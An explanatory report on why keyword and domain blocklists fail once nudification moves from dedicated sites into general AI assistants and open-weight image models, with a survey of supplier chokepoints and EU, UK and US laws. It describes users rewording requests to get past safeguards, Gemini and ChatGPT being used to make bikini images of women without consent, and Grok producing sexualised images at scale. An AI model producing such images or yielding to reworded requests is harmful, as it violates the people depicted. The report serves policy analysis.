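# Why Keyword and Domain Blocklists Fail When Harmful Capabilities Move into General-Purpose AI Models

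## How blocklists work and how one capability moved into general models

A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses that a computer system refuses to serve. A keyword blocklist contains words and is applied to text entered in a search box, an advertising form or an AI image generator. A domain blocklist contains web addresses, and an internet provider, browser or search engine checks it before letting a user through. App stores have similar rules about which apps they will not carry. Governments, schools and companies have long used such lists against gambling, pornography, piracy and malware.

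Blocklists now also cover software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The images are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and a site, app or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one is called a nudifier. For some years a nudifier was a distinct product with its own name and address. By late 2025 people were getting revealing pictures of real women out of ChatGPT and Gemini, assistants that most users open for tasks like writing an email or planning a trip. The public loses very little when a nudifier is blocked, but hardly anyone would accept a blocklist that included ChatGPT.

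### What a list compares, and where

A keyword filter checks the text a user typed against a list of words and phrases, usually after converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation. If it finds a match, it returns no results, shows a warning or refuses the request. Because the filter checks only spelling, a list that includes "undress" blocks both a man who wants to undress a colleague in a photo and a nurse who asks how to help a patient undress. Either request would get through if it were reworded to avoid the listed terms.

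The comparison can happen at several points. A search engine checks the query before it shows results, and an advertising system checks the text of the advert. An app store's reviewers check an app's name, description and screenshots before publication. An image generator checks the prompt, the written instruction to the model, before the model runs. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues) describes keyword checks as a common way for governments to make platforms censor themselves. The government may supply the terms or leave the platform to draw up its own. The survey also covers lists of image fingerprints. These lists let a service recognise copies of known pictures, but not a picture that a model has just generated.

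A domain blocklist works by interrupting the steps a browser takes to fetch a page. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes these steps for the address example.com/index.html. The browser looks up the numerical address of example.com in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, then connects to that address and requests the page. An internet provider can make its DNS server return a false answer or none, drop all traffic to the numerical address, or install a device that reads each request and blocks it if the page address is on the list.

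Encryption has mostly closed off that last method. HTTPS, the kind of connection that shows a padlock in the browser, encrypts the page address and everything the user types or uploads. The domain usually stays visible because one server may host many sites, so the browser has to name the one it wants at the start of the connection, and it usually sends that name unencrypted. Hall and colleagues list eight governments that filter widely by this name, including South Korea's and Turkey's.

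Even the domain may not stay visible for long. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way to encrypt the site's name. Where both browser and server support it, a network observer can see which large provider the user is connecting to, but not which site behind that provider. The DNS lookup or IP address can still reveal the site, unless the user encrypts the lookup and the site shares its address with others.

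A network filter can block a nudifier by its domain. When someone visits ChatGPT, the filter detects only ChatGPT's domain, whether the user is uploading a tax form or a photo of a classmate. Schools and employers are a partial exception because they can install their own certificate on devices they manage and decrypt the traffic. Barnes and colleagues point out that the firewall's administrator could then also read users' bank accounts and health records.

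### What a blocklist needs from its target

A blocklist works well when its target has a stable name, is used mostly for harm, and is available in only a few places. Barnes and colleagues' account of how blocks fail gives reasons for each of these conditions, though they do not present them as a list.

A domain blocklist identifies sites by name, so a blocked site can get around it by moving its content to a new domain. Whoever maintains the list has to keep adding entries and remove old ones once the offending content is gone. Nudifiers come and go quickly enough to make this a burden. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) collected 24 nudifier websites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, and four had gone offline before the last round of data collection in July 2024.

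How much legitimate use a block removes depends on the share of use that is harmful. A single domain or IP address often hosts both wanted and unwanted services, and a block removes both. This loss of legitimate use is called overblocking. It is small for dedicated nudifiers. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, 19 explicitly specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that the user should have the consent of the person in the picture. Some people may use such sites on photos of themselves, but it would be hard to argue that the sites exist for that purpose.

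The number of sources matters because a blocked user can go to a competitor. In 2019 there were few enough sources for a company to monitor. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that the code behind most amateur deepfakes (AI-made fake videos or pictures of real people) was in eight repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

Blocklist maintainers can partly keep up with changing names or a growing number of suppliers by adding entries faster, but this doesn't help when most of a target's users are innocent.

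### From DeepNude to the photo editor

Sexual deepfakes reached a wide audience in November 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), an audit by the security company Deeptrace, reported that many of the programs for making them required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. One service that made deepfakes for customers needed 250 photos of the target and two days of processing.

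DeepNude removed most of that effort. Its website opened on 23 June 2019 with a program for Windows and Linux that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. The free version put a large watermark across the image, and the $50 version had a small one. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* notes that the program was adapted from pix2pix, an open-source model that translates one kind of image into another. Its makers had trained it only on images of women, so it could not do the same to men.

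On 27 June the technology site Motherboard published a critical article about DeepNude, and the resulting traffic knocked the program's website offline within a day. The program had 95,464 active users in June, by its makers' count. The makers then withdrew it, saying that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", according to BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. Copies already downloaded still worked. GitHub banned the code, according to Silicon Republic's *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature*, but it kept circulating through other channels, and Ajder and colleagues found two new websites that offered a supposedly improved version from $1 a photo. In July the makers sold the program to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

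In its first week, DeepNude was a nearly ideal target for a blocklist because it had one name, one use and one official website. After its withdrawal, the name and use stayed much the same, but in less than a month people could get it from more places.

Open image models brought a bigger shift. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and published the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. Users soon adapted it by fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, and many did so with small add-on files called LoRAs. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that people can train a LoRA from a few images on consumer hardware and share it separately from the model. Twenty photographs can be enough to capture a person's likeness,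 according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open models on the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai, most of them sexual.

Running these models still took some skill, but from 2023 nudifier websites sold their output to people without it. That year, girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had turned their photos into nudes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, attributes the change to general-purpose models, which meant an abuser needed only an internet connection and a single photo. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, tracked 34 nudifiers and counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, a figure Ding and colleagues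 repeat. Indicator found that ten of the leading sites still drew over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

The same function then appeared in products not built for it. In December 2025, WIRED reported that users of Gemini and ChatGPT were turning photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays one case from a since-deleted Reddit thread, in which a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to undress her. In the same weeks, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images on the social network X.

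### Why nobody has to build it

An instruction-following image editor takes a picture and a written instruction, makes the requested change, and leaves the rest of the picture as it was. To do this for any instruction, the model has to learn the general skill of finding what the words refer to, removing it, and filling the gap with something that fits the pose, lighting and surroundings. The BBC's account of DeepNude describes much the same steps. The program located the clothes, masked them by matching skin tone, lighting and shadows, and filled in estimated physical features.

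In 2019, a developer had to train a program specifically for nudification. A general image editor performs the same operation whether it is replacing a winter coat with a summer dress for a shop's catalogue or a sari with a bikini. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* defines nudification as the use of generation or editing techniques to remove or alter clothing in an otherwise benign picture of a person, and notes that none of these techniques is malicious in itself. The abuse lies in the lack of consent, which may not be evident from the photo or the instruction.

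To generate full nudity, a model must also have learned from pictures of naked bodies. Many models could have done so, since researchers have found pornography in general-purpose training collections such as LAION-5B, as Ding and colleagues report. A developer can try to filter out pornography, but no developer of a useful photo editor will filter out swimwear.

So what a hosted assistant (one that runs on its provider's servers) refuses to do depends largely on policy. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on making image models forget particular concepts, gives a small example. In September 2026 its researchers asked a GPT-based image service to change a photo of the singer Taylor Swift so that nobody could recognise her. The service rejected the output, so the model had presumably already made the picture. When the researchers reworded the request, the service rejected the request itself, under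 its category for public figures. Two requests are too few to show how strict the service is in general, but here a rule stopped an edit meant to protect someone's privacy, and the paper states explicitly that the refusals do not imply a lack of ability.

### Wrappers, open weights and the map of suppliers

General models also make it easier to offer one capability under many names. A wrapper is a site or app that passes its users' requests to a model that someone else made. Five of the 20 nudifiers in the study by Gibson and colleagues also sold their highest-paying customers access through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests automatically. A buyer can use that access to offer the same function under a new name, and blocking the new site does not affect the model.

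A user with an open-weight model may not need a site, because the model can run on a home computer. No search box, app reviewer or network filter receives the request, so there is nothing to check against a blocklist. Some nudifier sites also run on open-weight models.

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, court cases and journalism, to map the technologies surrounding the abuse, which they sort into 11 kinds with five roles.

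| Role | Kinds of technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | LAION-5B; Stable Diffusion; nudifier sites, ChatGPT |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | X, sites devoted to sexual deepfakes |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Telegram groups; Google Search; Instagram adverts; Apple's App Store |
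| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | GitHub, Hugging Face; Cloudflare, Amazon |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Visa, PayPal |

The distinction between models and interfaces is the most useful one for judging blocklists, because keyword and domain lists mostly act on interfaces and the services that lead people to them, and one model can have many interfaces. Outsiders also can't easily trace an interface back to its model. Nudifier sites advertise that they use generative AI without naming the model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection. Their map shows who takes part but doesn't measure how much abuse would stop if any one participant withdrew.

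People disagree about where to intervene. Some would keep blocking named nudifiers and press their suppliers to drop them, because the sites rely on a few large companies. Of ten leading sites that Indicator checked, five used Cloudflare and six let users log in with a Google account. Others would place duties on anyone who offers a capable model, as the EU has done since 2 December 2026 under the ban described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban exempts tools with "adequate technical safeguards", a phrase from a Commission memo quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026). A third group would pursue the people who make, share or threaten to share the images, whatever tool they used. Most American state law already does this. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or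 their products.

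## The case for blocking named tools and their suppliers

People who want to keep blocking nudifiers don't expect to wipe out the capability. They argue that nudifiers are businesses, and that these businesses rely on larger companies that could refuse to serve them. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, has sued the operators of the most visited sites. In 2025, 47 attorneys general of US states and territories asked search engines and payment companies to act. Journalists at Indicator have counted the companies that keep the sites running. Pieced together from their work, the argument has four steps:

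1. Most people who make these images have no technical skill, so they use a commercial service instead of running a model themselves.
2. A commercial service needs other companies for hosting, sign-in, advertising and payment.
3. A few large companies supply most of the sites.
4. If those companies refuse, the sites become harder to find and pay for, and casual users give up.

Blocking doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If a student gives up at the payment page, the picture doesn't get made, even if a more determined classmate would have found another way. Supporters also don't worry much about overblocking. In February 2026, a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudifiers because "this functionality serves no good purpose" (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). One signatory, the child-safety organisation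 Thorn, said it rarely asks for an outright ban on any technology.

### Who uses nudifiers

Online forums give some evidence that skilled and unskilled users rely on different tools. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, from June to November 2025. The 4chan users traded models, LoRAs and instructions. On Reddit, the researchers found links to 54 commercial nudifiers, many in promotional posts. The nudification model mentioned most on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and only 18 times on Reddit.

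Forum posts can't show how large each group is, because most customers of a nudifier may never post about it. Website traffic gives a better idea of commercial use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The largest had 9 million. Not every visitor makes an image, and traffic counts miss anyone who runs a model at home, so the claim that most abusers are unskilled is plausible but still an inference.

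The sites cater to beginners. Gibson and colleagues went through the 20 nudifiers they studied as a new customer would, from the landing page to account deletion, but never uploaded a photo. Fourteen sites had some free features. Eight offered a free nude, but blurred it or covered it with a watermark large enough to make the user want to pay. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average and six cents at the lowest. Nine sites also offered to place the person in the photo in a sexual scene. Six never asked visitors to confirm they were adults.

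Affiliates and users do much of the selling. Eight of the 20 sites had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid affiliates 25% to 50% of the revenue from each customer they brought in. Five sites gave ordinary users free credits for recruiting others. One site that Chiu sued openly marketed itself as a way to get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates.

Because all 20 sites were commercial, Gibson and colleagues concluded that cutting off their income might help curb them. They also noticed that the sites were starting to share a vocabulary, which payment and sign-in companies could use to find them automatically. This would be a keyword list applied to merchants instead of users. A false match would do less harm than in a search box, because an employee could review the site before the company cut it off.

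### The companies behind the sites

Indicator's main evidence is *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 audit of 85 nudifier websites by Lakatos and Mantzarlis. They reviewed the sites by hand, inspected their source code and gathered data from outside services. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in through Google. Some accepted card payments using Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. They estimated the industry's revenue at about $36 million a year.

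ISD also found that the infrastructure was highly concentrated, with a smaller number of connected operators often running the sites. A supplier that identifies an operator could therefore cut off several sites at once. Losing a supplier can shut a site down. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it.

Advertising is the part of the supply that a platform can see most easily, because it sells the ad space itself. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025, but Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudifier adverts on Meta's platforms that year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) reported at least 4,431 more since 4 December, some apparently from scammers whose services did not deliver the promised nudes.

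Still, stopping the adverts might not reduce visits by much. According to ISD, display adverts brought only 2.7% of traffic to the ten largest sites, and social media 3.6%. Search engines brought 25%, links from other sites 16.1%, and 52.4% of visits were direct. Some direct visitors may have first heard of a site through an advert, so the figures probably understate how many visitors advertising recruits. But search looks like the more promising place to intervene, and the tools were easy to find there. 404 Media reported on researchers who tried three common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing. Each search led to at least one tool within the first 20 results, and on Bing the first result was a tool every time.

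State attorneys general took up both search and payments on 22 August 2025. In their letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, they pointed out that the companies already treat some searches differently (State Attorneys General, 2025). Someone who looks up suicide methods sees helplines, and a search for bomb-making mostly returns encyclopaedias and government pages. The attorneys general asked for similar warnings and redirection on searches for nudifiers. This is a keyword rule, but a fairly safe one, because a warning and better results would also help a worried parent or a journalist who may type the same words.

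The state attorneys general sent the other letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked how each company finds and removes sellers of nudification tools, and wanted the companies to be "actively working to identify and remove any such sellers". They cited as precedents Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub in 2020 and a card processor's more recent break with Civitai.

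The letters were polite requests that acknowledged the companies' free-speech rights. But one signatory, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), publicly told the payment companies to stop helping predators profit or face possible legal consequences. Five of the six payment companies did not immediately respond to questions from the trade publication Payments Dive.

### What the San Francisco suit achieved

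In August 2024, Chiu's office sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudifiers, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year. GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* quotes Chiu as saying "this is sexual abuse" and reports that the suit was the first against the makers of the tools.

Victims usually can't sue the sites, because the finished image has no mark that links it to the site that made it, as Chiu's deputy Yvonne Meré explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). That was a practical reason for a public prosecutor to go after the sites, since a prosecutor doesn't have to connect a site to a particular picture.

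By June 2025, ten of the most visited nudifiers were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and registries, which run endings such as .com, had helped take sites down. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. Legal experts warned that the litigation could bring wider free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

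In February 2026 Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve one. The number of closed sites had risen to 11, "at least in California". This was real progress for one city's lawyers, but it took 18 months, and ISD found 181 sites in its study that winter. Some of the defendants were overseas, and a site that blocks Californians can keep serving everyone else. Chiu said that "we need more people to take responsibility", including the technology companies that make the trade possible. A payment company, for example, can close an operator's account without finding the operator's home address.

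### The precedent from spam

Research on email spam did much to develop the idea of attacking an illicit trade through its suppliers. In 2011 a team of 15 computer scientists traced the businesses behind spam-advertised medicines, fake watches and pirated software. They followed the links, identified who provided the domain names and servers, and bought goods. They used a separate prepaid Visa card for each purchase so they could see which bank collected the money.

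Researchers obtained transaction records for 76 purchases of goods advertised in spam, and only 13 banks had handled the payments. When they weighted the results by spam volume, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the advertised goods. Other suppliers were concentrated too, and one registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains.

The researchers thought a good chokepoint required more than concentration, so they also asked how many alternatives a seller had and how hard it would be to switch. A domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. The team kept buying for four months and found that many sellers stayed with the same bank. Those that moved nearly always went to another bank already in the study, and only one new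 bank appeared.

For nudifiers, this reasoning makes the most striking numbers in Indicator's audit less important. If Google withdrew its sign-in button, a site could ask for an email address and password instead. Amazon and Cloudflare would be harder to replace, but other hosts exist. Payment should be the weak point, as long as customers want to pay by card and few companies will process those payments.

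The nudifiers in Gibson and colleagues' study had already moved partly away from card payments. Seventeen of the 20 accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Four gave discounts of 10% to 20% for using it. Only eight took PayPal, and seven took credit cards directly. The spam study didn't have to account for this alternative to cards, so its result can't be assumed to hold for nudifiers.

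Some evidence suggests that customers don't follow a seller into cryptocurrency. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) uses the leaked database of vDOS, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. During the two years it covers, researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal, and vDOS switched to Bitcoin. Customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch too. This is the best support for the friction argument, because the product stayed the same and only paying for it became less convenient. But a lost customer may have gone to a competitor instead of giving up.

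Nudifier operators have since made paying easier. ISD found that many sites show familiar card logos but send the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Some sites, and most of the Telegram bots that make these images, accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Customers who would never have opened a Bitcoin wallet can therefore pay in much the usual way. The chokepoint has moved to the intermediaries and the app stores, which are still identifiable companies. How well it works now depends on how quickly a site can replace an intermediary, which a count of suppliers doesn't measure.

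Payment companies would also have to sustain their efforts. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how investigators bought counterfeit goods to find the merchant account behind a site and report it to Visa or Mastercard. Rogue processors responded by filtering out suspected test purchases and sharing blacklists with each other.

### Cheap wrappers and general tools

One objection to blocking is that wrappers are cheap to rebuild, a problem Ding and colleagues liken to whack-a-mole. In Gibson and colleagues' study, the five sites that resold access to their models charged only $92 on average. Lakatos and Mantzarlis want suppliers to withdraw, but they call the trade "remarkably resilient" after two years of platform moderation, lawsuits and regulation.

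A defender of blocking can reply that copying a site is much easier than rebuilding its customer base. More than half of the visits to the largest sites are direct, presumably from people who already know the address. An operator who moves to a new name has to win those visitors back through search results and affiliates, and still needs a company to process payments. If the same few companies refuse each new version, the operator faces the same obstacles every time.

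The case for blocking is weaker against general tools. ISD found guides that recommended ordinary image editors and face-swapping tools, which seemed to lack safeguards against this use. ISD also lists clothes-changing tools, which the fashion industry uses legitimately. Visa has no reason to drop a clothing retailer's photo editor, and Google will not cut off Gemini. An open-weight model on a home computer doesn't need a payment processor. Using one takes skill, but people can learn. Medeiros and colleagues linked users who taught others to 56.3% of the cases in which a 4chan user became a creator.

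Blocking nudifiers can still deter people, but how much depends on what they can use instead. When the alternative was learning to run a model, losing access to a nudifier was a serious obstacle. It is a much smaller one for a user who would settle for a bikini picture, if an assistant already on their phone will make one from a single sentence. For full nudity or a sexual scene, blocking nudifiers can still deter a casual user, as long as the mainstream assistants refuse to make the image.

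## The case for duties on anyone who offers a capable model

A blocklist can keep casual users from reaching nudifiers, but it can't make ChatGPT or a photo editor refuse the same request. Some legislators and campaigners want the law to require such refusals. They argue that if the capability is in the model, whoever builds, offers or hosts the model should have to prevent the abuse, whatever the product is called. The sellers of a "nudify" app and a holiday-photo editor would both be responsible for what their software does to a picture of a real person.

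Some supporters of this view have already written it into EU law. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the new ban. He complained that victims had been left to seek a remedy after they discovered an image, and said, "Now we are stopping it at source". In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough".

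An audit of the politicians' own exposure gives some support to this complaint about timing. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women. Only eight had a manipulated image of them online at the time, but 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to the person's portrait or biography. A visitor can follow the link and make a fake image, but until someone does, the person has no image to report. This shows the limits of waiting for a victim to complain, though the audit can't show that duties on AI companies would have prevented any of this.

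Putting the duty on the model's provider also has a technical advantage. In January 2026, after Grok had been producing more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour, X restricted the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues point out that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app. A duty on the provider would have covered every interface. The provider can also check the request and the finished picture.

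Supporters disagree about how far the duty should go. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) want to ban only systems that lack reasonable safeguards. They argue that a provider shouldn't be liable for every conceivable misuse, because nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard, and that anyone else who removes the safeguards should be liable instead. Shultz and colleagues would go further, extending the ban to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and requiring app stores, payment companies and hosts to check whom they serve.

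### What the EU ban prohibits

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to the EU's AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

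A provider, roughly the company or person who puts an AI system on the market, can break the ban in either of two ways. The simpler is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Most nudifiers would fail that test on the strength of their own advertising. A provider of a general tool breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
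- Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

These conditions apply regardless of a product's name or advertising. A face-swapping app advertised only for party jokes is illegal if its users can reliably make nudes of real people and the company has done little to stop them.

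The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, or run classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a request or an output is forbidden. It can also restrict how people use the system, look for patterns of abuse and act on reports. None of these is compulsory, but the safeguards a provider chooses should together match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden output, or at least make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get round them. A keyword blocklist could be one of them, but a company that relied on it alone would have trouble calling it adequate once people were known to be rewording their requests.

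A company can still sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting real people, but its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of each person shown. A sentence about consent in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough.

The ban leaves out invented people, cartoonish pictures and edits that don't make an existing intimate image more explicit. It also leaves out realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The ban would therefore not cover most of the bikini pictures that people got out of Gemini and ChatGPT in December 2025, unless the swimwear left the breasts or buttocks exposed. "Put a bikini on her" was also one of the requests that made Grok notorious, so an assistant can comply with the ban and still make the kind of picture that brought assistants into this debate. The legislators' caution is understandable, because they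 wanted to protect virtual try-on apps, and a law that covered swimwear would reach much of online fashion.

### Whom the EU can fine

The AI Act binds providers who sell into the EU even if they are based elsewhere, according to the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also binds deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally. A deployer breaks the new ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, so an advertising agency that edits product photos with a badly protected tool does not break it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo at home is a matter for criminal law.

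Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Members of the public can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms. Most other cases go to national regulators. Germany's regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026).

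These powers are a much greater threat to Google or xAI than to an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. The Commission seems to expect this. On the first day of the ban, it used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudifiers. So even with a duty on the makers, the Commission needs the companies that lead users to their tools.

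### Purpose, use and missing safeguards

Ding and colleagues found that five of 63 American state laws explicitly target technology companies. Those in California and New York deal with platforms and websites where images circulate. Only those in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas address the technology used to make the images, and Minnesota joined them in May 2026. The four states chose very different wording.

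Tennessee's H0769 makes it an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology "designed for the purpose of creating" the prohibited material. The offence depends on what the developer built the tool to do, so a nudifier can be illegal before anyone has used it.

Under Arkansas's HB1529, the state's attorney general can sue the provider or developer of image generation technology that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company did not have "reasonable safeguards in place". The developer's intention is irrelevant, but the state can sue only after someone has made an actual image.

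Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it, or nudifying pictures on their behalf. As Ding and colleagues quote them, these duties make no exception for a company that tried to prevent the abuse. The researchers read the law as covering interfaces but not models.

By contrast, Texas's SB 441 makes it an offence for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but exempts the provider or developer of a "publicly accessible artificial intelligence application or software". Nudifiers are also publicly accessible, so a prosecutor could charge a nudifier's provider or developer only if the exemption had a condition that excluded them.

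The British ban grew out of an amendment by Baroness Bertin (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems broad enough to include a file of model weights. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused supplied it for that use, so renaming a nudifier as a fashion app would not help. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company officers who consented to the offence or connived in it are also liable.

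Suppose a man gets a realistic nude of a colleague from each of four products. The first is a nudifier site. The second is a general photo editor whose maker added no safeguards. The third is a hosted assistant that nearly always refuses such requests but fails this once. The fourth is a general image model that he downloaded and ran unaltered. On a plain reading, the laws apply to the suppliers as follows.

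| Law | Nudifier site | Photo editor without safeguards | Assistant that nearly always refuses | Downloadable general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, by its purpose | Yes, if the result is foreseeable and reproducible | No, if the safeguards are adequate and the provider corrects the failure | Unclear: the ban covers AI systems, and a model may be only part of one |
| UK offence | Yes | Unclear: would a reasonable person think the maker supplied it for this use? | Probably not | Probably not, unless someone adapted it for nudes |
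| Tennessee | Yes, if designed for the prohibited material | No | No | No |
| Arkansas | Yes, if it lacks reasonable safeguards | Yes | Unclear: were the safeguards reasonable? | Unclear: what is reasonable for a file that users can alter? |
| Minnesota | Yes | Yes | Unclear: does one failure mean the provider allowed it? | No for the model, on Ding and colleagues' reading; unclear for a site offering the download |
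| Texas | Unclear: depends on any conditions attached to the exemption | Exempt, subject to the same conditions | Exempt, subject to the same conditions | Probably exempt |

Tennessee's wording would have covered DeepNude in 2019, but it doesn't cover a general photo editor with carelessly built safeguards. Its purpose test has the same weakness as a blocklist, because both work only against products that exist mainly for abuse. Minnesota's wording covers the photo editor, but it may also punish the provider of an AI assistant for a single failure among millions of refusals.

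The EU and Arkansas rules both distinguish careless companies from careful ones, but the EU's wording looks easier to enforce. Arkansas has to prove that someone used a particular product to make a particular deepfake, and victims face the same problem when they try to sue a nudifier. A European regulator can run the system itself and check whether it repeatedly produces the forbidden output, without needing a victim's picture.

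The British offence covers a general tool only if its maker appears to have supplied it for this use. A separate part of the same Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

### Who decides what is reasonable

The obvious objection to the EU's approach is that nobody yet knows what "reasonable and adequate" means. A developer has to choose its safeguards now, with 7% of turnover at risk, and a court may rule years later that they were not enough. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the preamble also allows those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts might meet the second standard but not the first. A large company can afford lawyers and a safety team to handle the uncertainty,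 but a small one may leave the European market.

The European Commission is trying to narrow the question with draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. These will help but won't settle the matter, because the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the law means. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which cover the older prohibitions, are not binding. British police received non-statutory guidance on the new offence in October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

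Defenders of the open wording can reply that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. If the law had required a keyword filter, a company could install one, watch its users reword their requests, and remain within the law. Under the EU text, the company has to respond when it learns of the misuse. Courts also hold doctors and car makers to standards of reasonableness without a complete list of what they must do. This is a good answer in the long run, but the developer whose case comes first would still be unsure what the law requires.

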